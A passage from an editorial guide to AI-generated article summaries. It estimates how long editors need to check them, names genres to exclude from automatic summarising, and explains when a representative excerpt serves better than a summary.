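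Checking a summary takes up much of the time that AI saves. As a rough estimate, an editor needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word feature and another 20 to check ten statements. A publisher with 20 features a week would spend 15 hours a week on this. An author who knows the piece could work faster, but would still need to look up each statement.

Publishers can reduce the work by excluding some genres from automatic summaries. Satire and personal essays are good candidates for exclusion because much of their meaning depends on voice. Investigations that accuse named people should have a summary only if an editor checks every line of it.

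### When an excerpt is better

Some articles need an excerpt instead of a summary. A comic column may make its whole argument through jokes. In an essay with an unreliable narrator, a plain account of the narrator's opinions gives the wrong impression, and a full explanation spoils the effect. An excerpt is also better when the exact words are the news, as with a public apology or a disputed remark. If the notes on doubts and tone have become longer than the summary, that is a sign that an excerpt would work better.

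An excerpt can mislead too, so it should contain a complete step of the argument, including any reply to a view the writer rejects. It should come from a typical part of the article, with a note on who is speaking and whether the piece is satire. For the essay about the high street, an excerpt that begins with "The bypass killed the high street" has to continue at least to "and it is wrong", where the writer rejects that view.
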